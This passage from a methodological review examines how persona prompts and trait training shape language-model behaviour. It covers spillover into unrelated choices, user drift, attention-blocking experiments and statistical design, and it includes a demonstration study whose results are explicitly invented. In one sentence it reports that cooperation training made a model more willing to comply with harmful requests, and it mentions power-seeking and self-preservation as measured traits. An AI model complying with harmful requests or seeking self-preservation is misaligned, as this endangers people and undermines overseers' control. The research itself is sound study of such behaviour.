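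One reason is that the behavior was unstable. In the runs without personas, how often a model switched in one setting didn't predict how often it switched in the other (r = −0.02), and no questionnaire can predict a behavior that doesn't persist. The personas were also a poor test of traits. Kocielnik and colleagues chose the characters for their variety in occupation, background and personality, and much of that variety may not affect how many cards someone turns over.

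A positive result would also have been hard to interpret, because the persona prompt was in both conversations and could have been the shared cause, as with the social media posts.

The implicit bias results show why researchers need to specify the direction of a prediction in advance. Models that expressed stronger intentions to avoid bias made more stereotyped matches. The researchers count this as agreement with theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. But they also describe the task as a negative control, so a correlation near zero could have counted as a success too.

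### Prompting compared with training

A personality seems to carry over to unfamiliar tasks more reliably when a model is trained on it than when the model is prompted to adopt it. *More Than Just Style* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, November 2026), a benchmark, compared the two methods on four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using the thinking–feeling dimension of the Myers-Briggs scheme. The prompts told a model to make decisions "using objective logic and consistency" or "using empathy and personal values". The training used 12,159 pairs of responses and made the model more likely to produce the response in each pair that fit the intended personality.

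Prompts affected answers to a personality questionnaire more than training did. Llama 3.2 3B gave "feeling" answers 9% of the time with the thinking prompt and 93% with the feeling prompt, compared with 39% and 83% after training. The benchmark then tested how models interpreted ambiguous information, made decisions alone and responded in interactions. The table shows the same model's results on five of these tasks.

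| Response | No persona | Thinking prompt | Feeling prompt | Thinking training | Feeling training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls an indirect answer "unclear" | 24% | 3% | 6% | 3% | 72% |
| Chooses the riskier gamble | 54% | 23% | 23% | 51% | 70% |
| Picks the slot machine with less of a track record | 74% | 79% | 63% | 84% | 31% |
| Asks for more before accepting a film suggestion | 21% | 10% | 6% | 6% | 75% |
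| Accepts a travel proposal | 29% | 21% | 34% | 39% | 19% |

The two trained versions moved in opposite directions on every task. But the thinking and feeling prompts moved the model in the same direction on three of the five tasks, and their effects on the gambles were almost identical. A researcher who tested only the thinking prompt might conclude that logical characters avoid risk, but the feeling prompt reduced risk-taking about as much. In this model, adding a personality instruction apparently affected the gambles more than the choice of personality did.

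The training effects are large, but they don't establish a trait either. The researchers describe their statistical analysis as retrospective and exploratory, and there is no obvious reason to expect a feeling personality to prefer risky gambles. The effect on gambles may even come from the labels. The feeling-trained Llama chose the option labeled "B" in 91% of gambles, compared with 58% before training and 38% after thinking training. If the riskier gamble was usually "B", training may have taught the model to prefer the letter rather than the risk. The effects also varied between models, and on indirect answers the two trained versions of Qwen2.5 7B differed by less than four points.

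Liu and colleagues argue that trained preferences usually persist under an opposing prompt. They compared each trained model with the original, then added the opposite personality prompt and checked whether the difference kept its direction. They counted 102 of 138 comparisons (74%) as keeping it, but by the published figures, about 26 of those 102 showed no difference at all. Excluding those cases from both totals lowers the share to 68%.

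Even a difference that keeps its direction may come from the prompt. In the first row of the table, the feeling prompt alone lowers "unclear" answers from 24% to 6%. So if a thinking-trained model gives few "unclear" answers under the feeling prompt, that is weak evidence that its training persisted.

Giving the original and trained models the same prompt is more informative. With the thinking prompt, the feeling-trained Llama picked the less familiar slot machine 66% of the time, compared with 79% for the original model. Training had produced a gap of 43 points without a prompt, and 12 points remained under this opposing prompt. Liu and colleagues are right that some of the training effect persisted on this task, though the prompt removed most of it.

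### The same trait in different settings

If a trait affects behavior differently in different settings, it may have failed to transfer, or the differences may be appropriate to each setting. Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, favor the second explanation. They draw on Whole Trait Theory, which treats a trait as a distribution of momentary states. For example, an extravert is sometimes quiet but is more outgoing on average than an introvert.

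They used the same trait prompts in four kinds of conversation, two of which ended in a measurable decision. In a dispute over a refund, agents with high agreeableness reached a settlement 20% of the time and those with low agreeableness never did. When two agents had to agree on which artworks to rescue from a fire, they succeeded 90% of the time with high agreeableness and 70% with low. The effect of extraversion was less consistent. Extraverted agents agreed more often than introverted ones about the artworks (80% and 40%) but less often about the refund (10% and 20%).

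The agreeableness result isn't a held-out test, because the prompt for high agreeableness included "cooperative" and the one for low agreeableness included "argumentative" and "hostile". The extraversion result comes closer, since its prompt described someone outgoing and assertive and didn't mention compromise. But all the reported rates are multiples of 10%, which suggests only about ten conversations per condition. The refund result for extraversion may therefore be the difference between one settlement and two.

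Whole Trait Theory also can't explain these results without a prediction made in advance for each setting, because otherwise it can fit an effect in either direction. Agents with high neuroticism agreed about the artworks 90% of the time, compared with 30% for those with low neuroticism, yet they never settled the refund dispute. Agents playing insecure characters may give in easily, but that would explain only the agreement about the artworks.

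Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, tested how traits affect performance on tasks much further from personality, such as math problems and graduate-level science questions. They found neurons that were active at different rates in text showing high and low levels of a trait, then strengthened or suppressed those neurons while the model worked, so the test prompts contained no persona to obey. They used research on people to predict the effects, such as better performance with high openness and worse performance with high neuroticism. The results matched 14 of 19 predictions.

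Random guessing would match that many only about 3% of the time, but a general side effect of steering could also explain the result. In the four main models, all ten conditions (high and low levels of five traits) improved average performance on an instruction-following test by 11 to 15 points and reduced performance on a set of hard reasoning problems. A side effect of changing the neurons could appear at both high and low conscientiousness, but a trait effect should differ between them.

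Comparing the high and low levels of each trait removes the part of the side effect that they share. In this comparison, models performed better at the high level of every trait except neuroticism. This included agreeableness, for which the researchers had expected the direction to depend on the task. Steering toward the less flattering end of a trait may disrupt a model more, which would produce most of the predicted results even if particular traits had no link to particular abilities. To rule this out, researchers could steer the same number of random neurons, at strengths that disrupt the model's ordinary writing by the same amount.

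### No trait, or a narrow one?

When a persona has no effect on a held-out task, the prompt may have induced no trait, or only a narrow one. Human traits are often narrow too, and the studies of economic games showed that broad traits predict people's specific behaviors only weakly. Someone can be generous with friends and ruthless in business. The disagreeable agents that rarely closed a deal but coded almost as well as usual could likewise have a narrow trait.

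A single task can't settle the question when the expected effect is this small. Suppose a trait correlates with each of k tasks at r, and the tasks have nothing else in common. The correlation between the trait and the average score on all the tasks is

r × √k / √(1 + (k − 1) × r²)

With r = 0.20, this gives 0.20 for one task and 0.54 for ten. If there is no trait, the correlation stays near zero however many tasks the researchers add. A weak general trait should therefore be detectable across ten held-out tasks, if the researchers chose the expected direction for each one beforehand. *The Personality Illusion* used two behavioral tasks with its trait personas, which is too few.

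A narrow trait needs a different test, because adding unrelated tasks would dilute its effect. Researchers would have to state the trait's limits in advance and try several new tasks within them. For instance, a persona that makes a model reluctant to concede in a price negotiation might also make it reluctant to share credit for a joint report, but have no effect on how it comforts a friend. If the persona affects only price negotiations, calling the result a narrow trait adds little to saying that the model learned or followed a rule for negotiating. The same problem applies to the steering direction that made models turn over more cards but had little effect on how far they pumped a balloon.

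The evidence on trait prompts currently favors the first reading for broad traits, at least in the models researchers have tested. A weak trait could explain why the agreeable persona barely affected switching, but it does not explain well why opposite prompts had the same effect on gambles, or why a link between self-report and behavior disappears when the earlier answers are removed. The question is mostly open for narrow traits, because few experiments have specified a trait's limits and then tested several tasks within them.

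The answer may also differ between models. Zhou and colleagues tried to predict persona effects in one small open model directly from those in another. The median on the score they used for rewording was 0.47, where 1 is perfect. Researchers would need to repeat a held-out test in a second model before relying there on a persona that passed in the first.

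## Does the persona leave unrelated choices alone?

Besides affecting new tasks where it is relevant, a trait should leave unrelated choices unchanged. This requirement is called selectivity. Suppose a risk-seeking persona makes a simulated investor choose a volatile fund more often. If the persona also changes the investor's implied age, income and taste in colors, any of these could have affected the choice, so researchers can't attribute the whole difference to attitude toward risk.

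### A different person in each condition

*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) builds on Gui and Toubia's finding that a model fills in whatever a prompt leaves out. In its example, researchers test two AI health coaches on a simulated 30-year-old man, one that discusses exercise in technical terms and one that uses general terms. The model may then play a serious athlete with the first coach and a less active man with the second, a change the paper calls user drift. If the man is happier with the second coach, that may be because the model is playing someone easier to please.

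The average outcome in each condition therefore depends on which people the model plays there:

average outcome = sum over types of person of (share of that type in the condition × that type's average outcome)

The observed effect is the difference between the averages in the two conditions. It equals the true effect only if the shares are the same in both. Suppose athletes would rate either coach 6 out of 10 and inactive men would rate either coach 8, so neither coach is better for anyone. If the model plays an athlete in 80% of conversations with the technical coach and 20% of those with the general one, the averages are:

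technical coach: 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 8 = 6.4

general coach: 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 8 = 7.6

The general coach's 1.2-point advantage in the experiment comes entirely from drift. Drift in the other direction could hide a real advantage.

In these experiments the persona stays the same and something else changes. Drift is probably at least as likely when the persona is the treatment, because a personality description gives more clues about a person's age, job and tastes than a coach's vocabulary does.

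Nobody can observe the implied person directly, so Lin and colleagues use negative controls, which are questions whose answers the treatment could not change in a real person. In one experiment, simulated people defined only by age and sex read a sentence for or against prioritizing border security. They then said whether reducing illegal immigration should be a high or low priority. In separate branches of the conversation, they gave their race, citizenship, party, ideology and views on five other policies. Reading one sentence can't change a person's race, so if the racial mix differs between conditions, the model has simulated different people. Answers to these control questions differed between conditions, most of all in the small Gemma-3-4B.

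A question about terrorism is a weak control for a sentence about border security, because that sentence might well change a real person's answer. Race is a safer control but may miss the drift that matters. In an experiment on book recommendations, some models' demographic answers barely changed even though other signs pointed to drift. Small samples also produce some difference by chance, so researchers should compare the gap between conditions with the gap between two runs of the same condition.

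The proposed remedy is to write the missing details into the persona:

1. Ask the simulated people a few more questions about themselves in both conditions.
2. For each person, choose one set of answers at random from those collected in either condition.
3. Add those answers to that person's description in both conditions and rerun the experiment.
4. Repeat until the negative controls differ little between conditions.

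In the immigration survey, this reduced drift over successive rounds. In conversations about books and films, it worked for many models but barely changed the results for GPT-OSS-20B. The estimated effects changed in the early rounds and then stabilized, as expected if drift had been distorting them. But an estimate can stabilize while still biased if the added questions miss the attribute causing the bias.

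Adding common persona details (region, income, education and marital status) at first increased drift in several models. Adding religion and questions tied to the topic, such as whether the person works in an industry that employs many immigrants, reduced it.

Lin and colleagues suggest that more capable models drift more because they are better at inferring who would be in a given conversation. The evidence for this is mixed. Two of the weakest models drifted very little in the film experiment, but one of them, Gemma-3-4B, drifted most in the survey.

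### When the user has no preference

Adding details to a persona helps only if the model keeps them fixed. Ren and colleagues tested whether a model can do this for a person who has no preference on some matter.

The first test measured spillover in eight models, with the unrelated preference left unstated. A risk-seeking persona moved everyday choices, such as choosing between a vivid and a plain phone wallpaper, toward the bolder option in all eight. The shift was 10 percentage points in Kimi-K2.6, 38 in GPT-5.5 and 80 in Gemini 3 Flash. A cautious persona seemed to have no effect, but the comparison prompt already described a cautious user. After the researchers removed that description in a test of six open models, the cautious persona lowered bold color choices by 10 to 46 points.

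None of this violates an instruction, because the prompts said nothing about style. The main experiment therefore switched the user between high and low appetite for risk under three versions of the color preference:

- Unstated: the prompt does not mention color.
- Stated direction: "The user strongly prefers muted, understated finishes."
- Stated neutrality: "The user has no consistent leaning in colour saturation."

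When the prompt favors one option, a model can pass the test just by choosing it. The model can't do this when the prompt says the user is neutral between the colors. It then passes if it chooses the tangerine phone case equally often for risk-seeking and cautious users, whether that is half the time or always.

The researchers ran this test on 477 "held-out worlds", each combining a question with a scoring rule that made the assigned trait irrelevant to the unrelated choice. Some worlds paired risk with color, and others paired patience with a liking for audible feedback from devices. The table shows the share of worlds in which switching the trait moved the unrelated choice by more than 0.15 in total variation distance, followed by the average distance.

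| Model | Worlds shifting, direction stated | Worlds shifting, neutrality stated | Average distance, unstated | Average distance, neutrality stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1.7% | 76.3% | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 1.7% | 60.4% | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0% | 59.7% | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 52.0% | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.3% | 37.7% | 0.65 | 0.27 |

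Ren and colleagues call the difference between the first two columns the neutrality gap. Stating neutrality cut the average distance by more than half in Qwen2.5 but hardly changed it in Qwen3. The remaining shifts were systematic. In 1,237 of the 1,240 cases where a world shifted both with neutrality stated and with no preference stated, the two shifts went in the same direction.

The 477 worlds are less varied than their number suggests, because they reused the same 40 questions about unrelated choices. Between 20 and 34 of those questions shifted under stated neutrality. The prompts for four of the models also said that the description was relevant and to use it "wherever it bears on the choice", which might have encouraged spillover. But without any added instruction, 45% to 72% of worlds still shifted.

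A second test used 200 newly written questions, 160 of them about unrelated choices. Between 51% and 81% of those 160 shifted under stated neutrality, while at most one of 320 comparisons per model shifted under a stated direction. The table shows how many of the 40 questions of each kind shifted under stated neutrality.

| Model | Risk: vivid or muted color | Risk: red or blue | Patience: sound | Patience: layout |
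|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 40 | 39 | 13 | 38 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 40 | 18 | 35 | 34 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40 | 33 | 30 | 4 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 40 | 0 | 12 | 40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40 | 3 | 31 | 8 |

The first column fits the stereotype of a daring person who likes loud colors. OLMo-2 and Qwen3 almost stopped shifting when the choice was between an equally saturated red and blue. A stereotype about boldness does not explain why patience changed the choice between horizontal and vertical layouts in three of the models.

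When the prompt stated that the user was neutral, the persona kept almost all of its intended effect, so the models were not ignoring the prompt. Stating a preference sometimes weakened that effect. On ten of the new questions about risk, saying that the user liked muted colors left OLMo-2 with 12% of its usual risk effect and Qwen3 with 31%, although Mistral kept 93%. Adding details to a persona to prevent drift can therefore change the effect the experiment is meant to measure.

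Other remedies also had drawbacks or little effect. With detailed life stories, 41% to 71% of worlds still shifted. In a test on GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6, telling the model not to let the trait affect unrelated choices contained the spillover in only 5 of 31 cases. Limiting the trait to decisions about risk or money and asking for ordinary, understated tastes elsewhere contained it in 23, but this instruction gives the user a preference for plain things. The open models could ignore the risk description almost perfectly when the prompt named the attribute that should decide the question, though the researchers tried this only with stated directions.

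The neutrality test covers only open models with 9 to 32 billion parameters, and larger models may do better. When a prompt described the user's everyday style as ordinary, GPT-5.5's choices on 94 style questions still changed with the risk description, but only by 5 to 9 points on average.

### Color labels on an investment

Spillover can also distort the effect the researcher wants to measure. Ren and colleagues asked simulated users to choose between a volatile and a stable fund in 60 investment questions. The prompt said that the user had no color preference and that the brochure colors were random. They then switched which fund had the vivid brochure. They measured the risk effect as the difference between risk-seeking and cautious users in the probability of choosing the volatile fund.

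| Model | Risk effect, volatile fund vivid | Risk effect, stable fund vivid | Correct reports of no color preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-32B | 0.982 | 0.446 | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.991 | 0.492 | 97.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.938 | 0.682 | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.000 | 0.984 | 100% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.840 | 0.872 | 64.6% |
| Average | 0.950 | 0.695 | 86.4% |

Swapping two irrelevant words reduced the estimated effect by an average of 25.5 percentage points, with large gaps in three models and almost none in the other two. Misunderstanding the funds probably doesn't explain the gaps, since the models identified the more volatile fund 99% of the time.

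Averaging over both color arrangements is the standard solution, but it only partly works here. In four of the five models, the averaged risk effect was 72% to 88% as large as the effect without color labels. Leaving out the colors is safer when the experiment doesn't need them.

The last column of the table is a problem for manipulation checks, which rely on the kind of model reports it measures. Qwen3 correctly reported 97.5% of the time that the user had no color preference, yet its risk effect halved when the colors changed. Mistral gave the least accurate reports but had almost no gap.

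The 160 new questions about unrelated choices show the same gap between what the model reports and what it chooses. In 777 of 800 combinations of model and question, the model reported the user's neutrality with at least 90% accuracy, but its choice was stable in only 262 of those, about a third. In the other 23 combinations, the report was less accurate and the choice always shifted. Failing the reporting check therefore suggests that the choice will shift, but passing it is only weak evidence that the model will act on what it reports.

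### Blocking access to the persona

Ren and colleagues looked for the source of the spillover by selectively blocking attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier parts of a text. The risk description could change how the model processes the neutrality statement, or it could directly affect how the model compares the options. Blocking attention from the neutrality statement to the risk description reduced spillover only in Gemma-2. Blocking attention from the options and the final question to the risk description cut spillover by 72.1% to 87.8% in the five models, which still correctly reported that the user was neutral.

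The same block also destroyed the effect the persona was supposed to have. Attention works through many separate units called heads, so the researchers tried blocking only those that contributed most to the spillover. These are averages over the five models:

| Heads blocked | Spillover (average distance) | Intended risk or patience effect kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.328 | 99.7% |
| Top 5% | 0.226 | 90.4% |
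| Top 10% | 0.161 | 70.9% |
| Top 20% | 0.096 | 51.8% |
| All | 0.065 | 2.9% |

The last row is unsurprising, because a model that can't access the risk description while comparing two funds can hardly act on it. The partial blocks are more informative, because they could have removed the spillover while sparing the intended effect, but didn't. However, the researchers ranked heads only by their contribution to unrelated choices. Ranking them by how much more they contributed to unrelated choices than to intended ones might have found a more selective set.

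Another intervention, removing certain patterns from a model's internal activity, suggests that the intended effect can be partly separated from the unrelated shift. When models gave ratings on a seven-point scale, this removed 56% to 86% of the unrelated shift and kept 86% to 99% of the intended effect. When models chose between two options, the same patterns accounted for only 13% to 31% of the shift, so the method does not yet help with the forced choices that most games use.

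The researchers also tested why stating a preference reduces spillover. They replaced the information the model draws from the neutrality statement with information from a stated preference, while keeping the model's attention to each part of the prompt the same. This cut spillover by 87% to 99%. Changing only the attention had a much smaller and less consistent effect. Apparently, a stated preference outweighs the influence of the risk description, while a statement of neutrality doesn't counter it. This fits the instruction view fairly well. "Prefers muted finishes" specifies which option to choose, but "no consistent leaning" doesn't, so the model falls back on its associations with risk.

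### Do risk-takers like bright colors?

Some spillover may be realistic, because human traits are correlated. Ren and colleagues cite studies linking sensation seeking to musical taste, and linking the Big Five traits to how much people care about visual design. If risk-takers buy brighter phone cases, a simulated population of risk-takers should too.

This defense of spillover works well when the prompt leaves the preference unstated and the aim is to predict a population. It works less well when the prompt says the persona is neutral. A correlation between risk-taking and color preference helps in guessing a stranger's taste, but not once the prompt has said that this person has no color preference. Even a realistic correlation is a problem for a claim about a trait's effect, because the outcome may depend on the correlated attribute and not on the trait.

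The models treat the link partly as a statistical one. The researchers left color preference unstated and showed the models 16 example users in whom the two attributes had a strong positive or negative correlation. The spillover grew when the correlation was positive and reversed, on average, when it was negative. When the examples showed no correlation, the spillover kept its usual direction in all five models, as one would expect if a model starts with a belief about risk-takers and gives it up only when shown strong evidence against it.

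In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) compared spillover among 24 traits with the correlations between those traits in people. They raised one trait at a time in three models, using system prompts, examples and two kinds of training, and measured how much the other traits changed. With every method, the unintended changes were typically about a quarter as large as the intended one. Some of these changes are legitimate, since traits such as power-seeking and self-preservation overlap in meaning.

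Correlations between traits in people only weakly predicted the spillover from fine-tuning, with a rank correlation of 0.32, or 0.41 for the pairs of traits most strongly linked in people. The three models' spillover patterns correlated with one another at about 0.69, which means that much of the spillover is systematic but doesn't follow the human pattern. For example, training a model to cooperate lowered its agreeableness and made it more willing to comply with harmful requests. Some changes appeared whichever trait the researchers targeted, which suggests that they are side effects of the procedure. The comparison with people is rough because Claude Opus 5.5 supplied the human correlations from its knowledge of the literature, and some of the 24 traits have no close human counterpart.

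Control personas with unrelated traits help show whether the spillover comes from risk in particular. Ren and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6 with a punctual persona and a detail-oriented one, asking for ratings on a seven-point scale between plain and striking options in visual style, communication and background sound. The risk-seeking persona moved ratings away from the middle of the scale 99% of the time, compared with 12% for the two controls. Adding a personality is therefore not enough to produce the shift. The word "risk" isn't necessary either, because the risk-seeking persona was described as willing to accept a worse outcome for a larger possible gain, and the invented name DAX-7 had a similar effect.

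These controls also count against the realistic reading, though less directly. A real correlation between risk-taking and taste would be a tendency with many exceptions, like the weak correlations between personality and behavior in economic games. A shift in 99% of ratings would mean that almost no risk-takers have ordinary tastes. The spillover may be in a realistic direction but seems too large.

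The gap between 99% and 12% may still overstate how much risk differs from other traits, because punctuality and attention to detail are milder. Someone who double-checks their work sounds less dramatic than someone who accepts losses for a chance at a bigger gain. Testing an equally dramatic control persona, such as someone who has never been late and ends friendships over lateness, would show how much of the spillover comes from intensity alone.

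## A study design that can tell the explanations apart

Each control in the earlier sections rules out only one or two explanations, so a convincing study needs several controls at once. The study below tests whether low agreeableness makes a model less generous in a sharing game. Its results are invented to show how researchers would interpret them.

### The game and the prompts

The model divides tokens with an anonymous recipient in 40 versions of the task, each with a different story. In each version it chooses between two options. "Share" gives each of them 5 tokens. "Keep" gives the recipient 1 token and the model 9 tokens in half of the versions and 6 in the other half, so the model gives up either 4 tokens or 1 token by sharing.

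The recipient makes no move, so a model's decision to keep the tokens can't be a defense against expected hostility.

| Condition | What the prompt adds to the rules | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | Nothing | The starting point |
| Control personas | Rewordings of "You are a helpful assistant" | The effect of any description |
| Unrelated trait | "Very unimaginative, very uncreative" and so on | The effect of any harsh description |
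| Harsh adjectives | "Very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish" and so on | The usual persona effect |
| Neutral paraphrases | Sentences such as "You seldom go out of your way for other people" | The effect without loaded words |
| Behavioral examples | Past choices, such as not helping a neighbor move, with no trait named | The effect without a description |
| Bystander | The harsh adjectives, applied to Dana, who is not playing | Word association |
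| Direct instruction | "Always take the option that gives you more tokens" | Obedience |

The bystander condition also needs a version that describes Dana neutrally. None of the behavioral examples involves dividing anything, because an experiment measures instruction-following if its prompt specifies the task too closely, as Lin warns.

Using both paraphrases and examples protects against a result that depends on one way of conveying the persona. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) told seven models about a user's gender, race or age in six ways, including names, explicit statements and past conversations. The models' average answers were highly correlated across the six, but the differences between demographic groups varied enough to change the conclusions about bias. Explicit statements produced stronger bias than subtler cues.

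Each condition that adds text has 20 wordings. Before the study, people who don't know its purpose rate how agreeable each described person sounds. The researchers keep only neutral paraphrases that match the harsh prompts on this rating, so a weaker effect can't come from a milder character.

The model plays the game both with the ordinary option names and with randomly chosen letters in their place. It also does ten held-out tasks, such as answering a colleague who wants to swap shifts at short notice. The researchers write down in advance which answers to these tasks count as obliging. The model also makes choices that agreeableness should not affect, such as between a horizontal and a vertical calendar.

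### Invented results and what to compare

The first three columns of results are percentages. The last column is the average total variation distance from the control personas on the unrelated choices, multiplied by 100. For the control personas, it is the distance between two random halves of their wordings, which shows how much difference to expect from rewording and chance.

| Condition | Shares, ordinary names | Shares, letters | Obliging answers, held-out tasks | Shift in unrelated choices |
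|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 74 | 70 | 80 | 4 |
| Control personas | 70 | 68 | 78 | 3 |
| Unrelated trait | 66 | 65 | 75 | 9 |
| Harsh adjectives | 10 | 22 | 48 | 15 |
| Neutral paraphrases | 34 | 36 | 58 | 5 |
| Behavioral examples | 40 | 41 | 60 | 5 |
| Dana, described neutrally | 69 | 68 | 78 | 3 |
| Dana, harsh adjectives | 60 | 65 | 76 | 4 |
| Direct instruction | 4 | 4 | 77 | 3 |

These are the main contrasts:

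| Quantity | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect of the harsh persona | 70 − 10 | 60 |
| Effect beyond that of any harsh description | 66 − 10 | 56 |
| Part due to loaded wording | 34 − 10 | 24 |
| Effect that remains with neutral wording | 70 − 34 | 36 |
| Part that depends on the option names | (70 − 10) − (68 − 22) | 14 |
| Effect of the same words about Dana | 69 − 60 | 9 |
| Effect of the direct instruction | 70 − 4 | 66 |
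| Held-out effect with neutral wording | 78 − 58 | 20 |
| Spillover from the harsh persona | 15 − 3 | 12 |
| Spillover with neutral wording | 5 − 3 | 2 |

Loaded wording accounts for 24 of the 60 points, or 40%. The remaining 36 points meet the definition of a trait effect fairly well. They persist with neutral wording, a similar effect appears when the prompt gives only examples, the held-out answers move in the predicted direction, and the unrelated choices barely move. Testing only the harsh adjectives would have revealed a real effect but exaggerated its size.

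The direct instruction reproduces the whole drop in sharing and slightly more. This result is not very informative by itself, because an instruction can produce almost any rate of sharing. On the held-out tasks, the instruction lowers obliging answers by 1 point and the harsh persona lowers them by 30, so the harsh persona does more than instruct the model about tokens.

The cost of sharing provides another comparison. These are the sharing rates with ordinary option names:

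| Condition | Sharing costs 1 token | Sharing costs 4 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Control personas | 85% | 55% |
| Neutral paraphrases | 54% | 14% |
| Harsh adjectives | 12% | 8% |
| Direct instruction | 4% | 4% |

The model still responds to the cost with the neutral paraphrases, as an ordinary selfish person would, but it hardly does with the harsh adjectives. The low rates don't explain this, because the gap between the two columns is also smaller in log-odds: 0.45 with the harsh adjectives, 1.53 with the control personas and 1.98 with the neutral paraphrases. The harsh persona's weak response to cost and its spillover both suggest that it is partly a caricature.

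### Why the parts need not add up

The contrasts can't be treated as shares of the total, because the 66 points from the instruction alone exceed it. Some contrasts also overlap. The loaded wording accounts for 24 points with ordinary option names but only 36 − 22 = 14 when letters replace the names, so 10 of its points also depend on the names.

The shares also depend on the scale. In log-odds, the total effect is −3.04 and the effect with neutral wording is −1.51, so loaded wording accounts for 50% of the total instead of 40%.

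A more serious problem arises when either of two causes could produce the whole effect. Suppose the harsh prompt both creates a selfish disposition and acts as an order to keep the tokens, and either alone would lower sharing to 10%. Sharing would still fall to 10% if a paraphrase removed the order, which suggests that the order contributes nothing, but a direct instruction to keep the tokens would produce the same drop, which suggests that the order explains all of it. Both measurements would be correct, but neither would give the order's share of the effect.

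The study should therefore report each contrast separately and look for the explanation that fits the whole pattern:

| Explanation | Neutral wording and letters | Harsh words about Dana | Held-out tasks | Unrelated choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | Effect remains | No effect | Move as predicted | Don't move |
| Order about the game | Effect remains only if the paraphrase still implies the order | No effect | Don't move | Don't move |
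| Lexical leakage | Effect mostly disappears | Effect appears | Don't move, unless their words match | Don't move, unless their words match |
| Caricature | Effect often shrinks, and cost matters little | No effect | Move, often too far | Move |
| Demand effect | Effect remains if the purpose is still clear | Possible effect | Move if the purpose is clear | Don't move |

A demand effect can look exactly like a trait effect. To separate them, the researchers can add a sentence predicting more sharing to some prompts and one predicting less to others. If the persona's effect hardly changes, a demand effect is a weak explanation for it.

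### A thousand runs of one prompt

The neutral condition has 20 paraphrases because the conclusion is supposed to apply to neutral descriptions in general. If a psychologist finds that people read 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs, the difference may come from those particular words and not from a general difference between nouns and verbs. In 1973, Clark gave the name "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" to the mistake of analyzing a sample of language as though it were all the language of interest.

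Controlling for differences between test items can change a study's conclusions. An earlier study rewrote 100 school math problems, with 50 new versions of each, and reported that models consistently did worse on the new versions. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 open models, allowed for differences in difficulty between the original problems, and found a statistically significant change in only 8 models. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers, and controlling for this removed the significance in half of those cases.

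The usual solution is a mixed-effects model, which treats the wordings and scenarios as random samples:

log-odds of sharing = baseline + effect of condition + deviation of this wording + deviation of this scenario

The persona may also matter more in some scenarios than in others, so the statistical model should let the effect of the condition vary by scenario. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) gives short code for a similar model.

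More runs cannot replace more wordings. With W wordings and n runs of each, the uncertainty in a condition's average sharing rate p is roughly

standard error = √(s² / W + p(1 − p) / (W × n))

where s is the standard deviation of the true sharing rate between wordings. Suppose s is 10 percentage points and p is 34%. Ignoring differences between scenarios, the standard errors are:

| Wordings | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error |
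|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10.1 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10.0 points |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 2.7 points |

Treating 1,000 runs of one wording as 1,000 independent observations would give a standard error of 1.5 points, almost seven times too small. The runs measure that one prompt precisely but give little evidence about how another description of the same person would work. Lin makes the same point about treating 1,000 completions as 1,000 participants.

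In an extreme example, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) treated three repeated runs as the sample and found differences between conditions of more than 30 standard deviations. Psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large. The paper warns against reading this as an ordinary effect size, since the runs differed only through small irregularities on the server.

Running each prompt only once causes the opposite problem, because chance variation between answers can then look like an effect of the prompt (*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, 2026).

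Testing several AI models raises the same issue. Lin advises treating results from fewer than about five models only as descriptions of those models. A study of four models could report that the persona worked in three, but not that it works in 75% of language models.

### Showing that an effect is absent

The design predicts no effect in several cases. A non-significant result doesn't confirm these predictions, because the study may have been too small to detect a difference. For example, the 12 non-significant math results don't prove that those models handled the new versions equally well.

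An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out effects large enough to matter in either direction. Researchers first choose Δ, the smallest effect that would matter. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains that they should do this before seeing the data. At the usual 5% level, the data rule out effects that large if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ.

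For the sharing study, Δ could be 5 points. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) justified the same margin by noting that the differences of interest were 30 to 48 points, and repeated the test with margins of 3 and 7. Five points is also only a quarter of the drop that the human data imply for a very disagreeable person.

With invented intervals, three of the comparisons might come out like this:

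| Comparison | Estimated drop | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction, held-out tasks | 1 | −2 to 4 | Negligible |
| Unrelated trait, sharing game | 4 | −1 to 9 | Undecided |
| Harsh words about Dana, sharing game | 9 | 6 to 12 | Large enough to matter |

An ordinary significance test would not distinguish the first two results, since both intervals include zero.

Very large samples have the reverse problem: even a trivial effect becomes statistically significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) had more than 11,000 paired trials, so it reported the narrowest margin its data supported instead of choosing one. That margin is informative, but *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) cautions that a margin taken from the data only excludes effects of that size or larger. If the narrowest supported margin for Dana were 12 points, the study would have ruled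 out an effect of 12 points or more, but it would not have shown that word association is harmless.

Statistical significance alone is especially weak evidence in simulations. *This human study did not involve human subjects* cites a comparison of model simulations with 156 published experiments. The models produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

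### Several traits measured in several ways

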